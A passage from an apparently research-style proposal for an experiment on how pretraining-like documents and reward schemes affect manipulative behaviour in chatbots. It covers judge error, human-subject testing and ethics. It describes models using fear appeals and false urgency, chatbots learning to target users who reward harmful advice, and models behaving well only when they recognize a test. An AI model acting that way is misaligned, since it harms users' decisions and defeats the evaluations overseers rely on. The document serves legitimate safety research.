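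The experiment needs 36 reinforcement learning runs, four in each of nine cells. The company should create each prior four separate times, giving 12 starting models, so that it doesn't mistake chance differences between models for the effect of the character. Training each starting model under all three rewards lets the company compare rewards on the same model, which removes much of the chance variation. With four checkpoints per run, each test would need about 62,000 conversations, which simulated users could supply fairly cheaply.

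Using a very small model would save money but might make the experiment uninformative, since documents had almost no effect on the smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried. It would be better to start with the four cells in the made-up example, which need 16 runs, and add the other cells only if the priors last long enough during training to be compared.

### Checking the priors, the rewards and the judge

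Before any reinforcement learning, the company should confirm that the three starting models manipulate at clearly different rates in conversation. It could require at least 20% for the manipulative model and at most 2% for the candid one, and abandon any version that missed its target. Questionnaires are not enough, since OpenAI's documents affected answers to written dilemmas but hardly affected most conversations. The models should also be equally capable, since a less capable model might manipulate less just because it writes worse replies. Khursheed and colleagues found that training on documents temporarily lowered scores on science questions and on following instructions.

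The priors may also fade for reasons unrelated to the reward for influence. *Shared SFT Lessons* further trained two released versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3, both already trained to behave well, on harmless data. Their misconduct in agent tests rose back toward the original level, though it rose less in the version with midtraining. A researcher who compared a model only before and after training with the reward for influence would attribute such drift to the reward, so the experiment includes the silent cells, which train without that reward, to measure the drift separately.

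To check that the silent reward favors neither manipulation nor candor, the company can compare scores within pairs of replies to the same message, one from the manipulative model and one from the candid model. The acceptable average difference depends on β. If β is 0.05, an average advantage of 0.01 points for manipulative replies would raise the log-odds of manipulation by 0.2. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating the average to within 0.01 takes about 1,500 pairs. The company should also choose checkpoints by a fixed number of steps, because choosing those with the happiest users would reward influence again.

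A judge's mistakes can look like an interaction. If a judge catches 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the four rates in the made-up table would appear as 22%, 56%, 7% and 14%, and the interaction would come out at about 0.7 instead of zero. False alarms cause most of the distortion because they inflate low rates proportionally more. The same judge would double the number of conversations needed to distinguish 5% from 10%, to about 870. People should therefore check random samples from every cell, including conversations the judge passed, and the company should use the error rates they find to correct its estimates.

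The untrained tests could use scenarios from *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 four-turn scenarios in areas such as consumer advice and life planning. It scores 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. But the scenarios give the assistant a hidden objective, and the judge scores its private reasoning along with its replies. The company would need to remove the objective and score only what the user can see. It should also use different models to play the user and to judge the conversations, because Yue and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o for both.

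A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. This would distort the comparison if some of the priors or rewards made recognition more likely, as stories about AI safety tests easily could. The company could build its tests from real conversations and have a second model check the written reasoning for signs that the first suspects a test. It could also repeat some tests after telling the model that the conversation is an evaluation. If telling it changes behavior in one cell much more than in the others, the main comparison isn't reliable.

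### Measuring whether people decide worse

Simulated users can't replace people in experiments that test whether manipulation works. Yue and colleagues found that simulated users' resistance fell steeply as the manipulation score rose, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for 13 models in five kinds of scenario. Akbulut and colleagues found no such simple relationship with real participants. Manipulative cues were also more common in the conversations they generated with simulated participants than in those with real ones.

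Their Google DeepMind study is the best available template for a test on people. It had 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Roughly a third of the participants in each domain read one-sided information on cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a covert goal, but its instructions were to use particular manipulative cues with one group and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation with the other.

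Participants recorded their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act, for example by giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred. In the health study, those who chose sleep as their topic compared a fast supplement that could cause grogginess with a slower, gentler one.

The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people by having a judge model check its replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They had tested the judge against 5,401 human annotations of 499 messages, mostly about public policy, so they used it only on the policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two groups in the policy study did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views or acted on them. Appeals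 to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

Success in this study means a person moved toward the model's goal, which honest persuasion can also achieve. A test of manipulation has to measure whether people made worse decisions than they would have if informed. The company could add a group that reads a balanced fact sheet, as in the reward for training. It could also ask participants beforehand what matters most to them, such as avoiding grogginess, and count how many choose the supplement that is worse for that priority. The comparison with one-sided cards can also understate the model's influence. In the health study, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, possibly because the cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually convincing.

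To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in poor choices, the company needs about 385 people per group, close to the average of about 370 per group in the DeepMind studies. Detecting an interaction of similar size across four cells takes about twice as many people per cell, or roughly 3,100 in all, before allowing for differences between training runs. Because of those differences, the company should spread the participants over all the runs in each cell instead of testing one representative model.

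### The ethics of building a manipulator

Training the nine kinds of model on simulated users harms nobody directly, but it deliberately produces models that are good at misleading people. The company should keep the weights of the worst ones private and delete them when the study ends. It could publish the method and results without the most effective replies. Khursheed and colleagues published only short excerpts of their models' harmful answers, and noted that their recipe requires control over the training reward.

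Testing such models on people is harder to justify. Akbulut and colleagues had approval from an ethics board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, and they consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They limited the danger by inventing the supplements, funds and charities, so nobody took a pill or made a real investment. Afterward, participants watched a video and read an explanation, then had to pass a quiz about it.

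Those precautions may not be enough for a model trained to manipulate. The researchers told Gemini which cues to use, but a trained model might discover tactics that nobody anticipated. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to identify the few users who would reward harmful advice. A similar model could target the most suggestible people in a study and then move from supplements to personal matters. A live monitor should be able to block a reply before the participant sees it, but this would also reduce the effects the study is trying to measure.

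Consent is difficult too, because people who know the chatbot's exact goal will be on their guard. Participants could agree in advance that the chatbot may mislead them, without learning which version they will get. They should be able to withdraw their data after researchers explain the experiment, and the researchers should contact them again about a week later, since people can keep believing something false after it has been corrected.

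It would be right to exclude people with serious sleep problems, gambling problems or recent mental illness, but researchers would then learn little about the users most at risk. A less risky option is to have participants read pre-screened transcripts and make choices for a fictional user. Participants would have no personal stake in those choices, but researchers could still learn whether the replies mislead anyone.

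The case for testing people is that companies may already train chatbots on user approval without measuring the harm, which could expose far more people to manipulation, without supervision, than a small study with invented supplements would. This justifies testing people only where simulated users can't answer the question, so the company should finish the simulated experiment first and then bring in people for the few comparisons that would change what it does.
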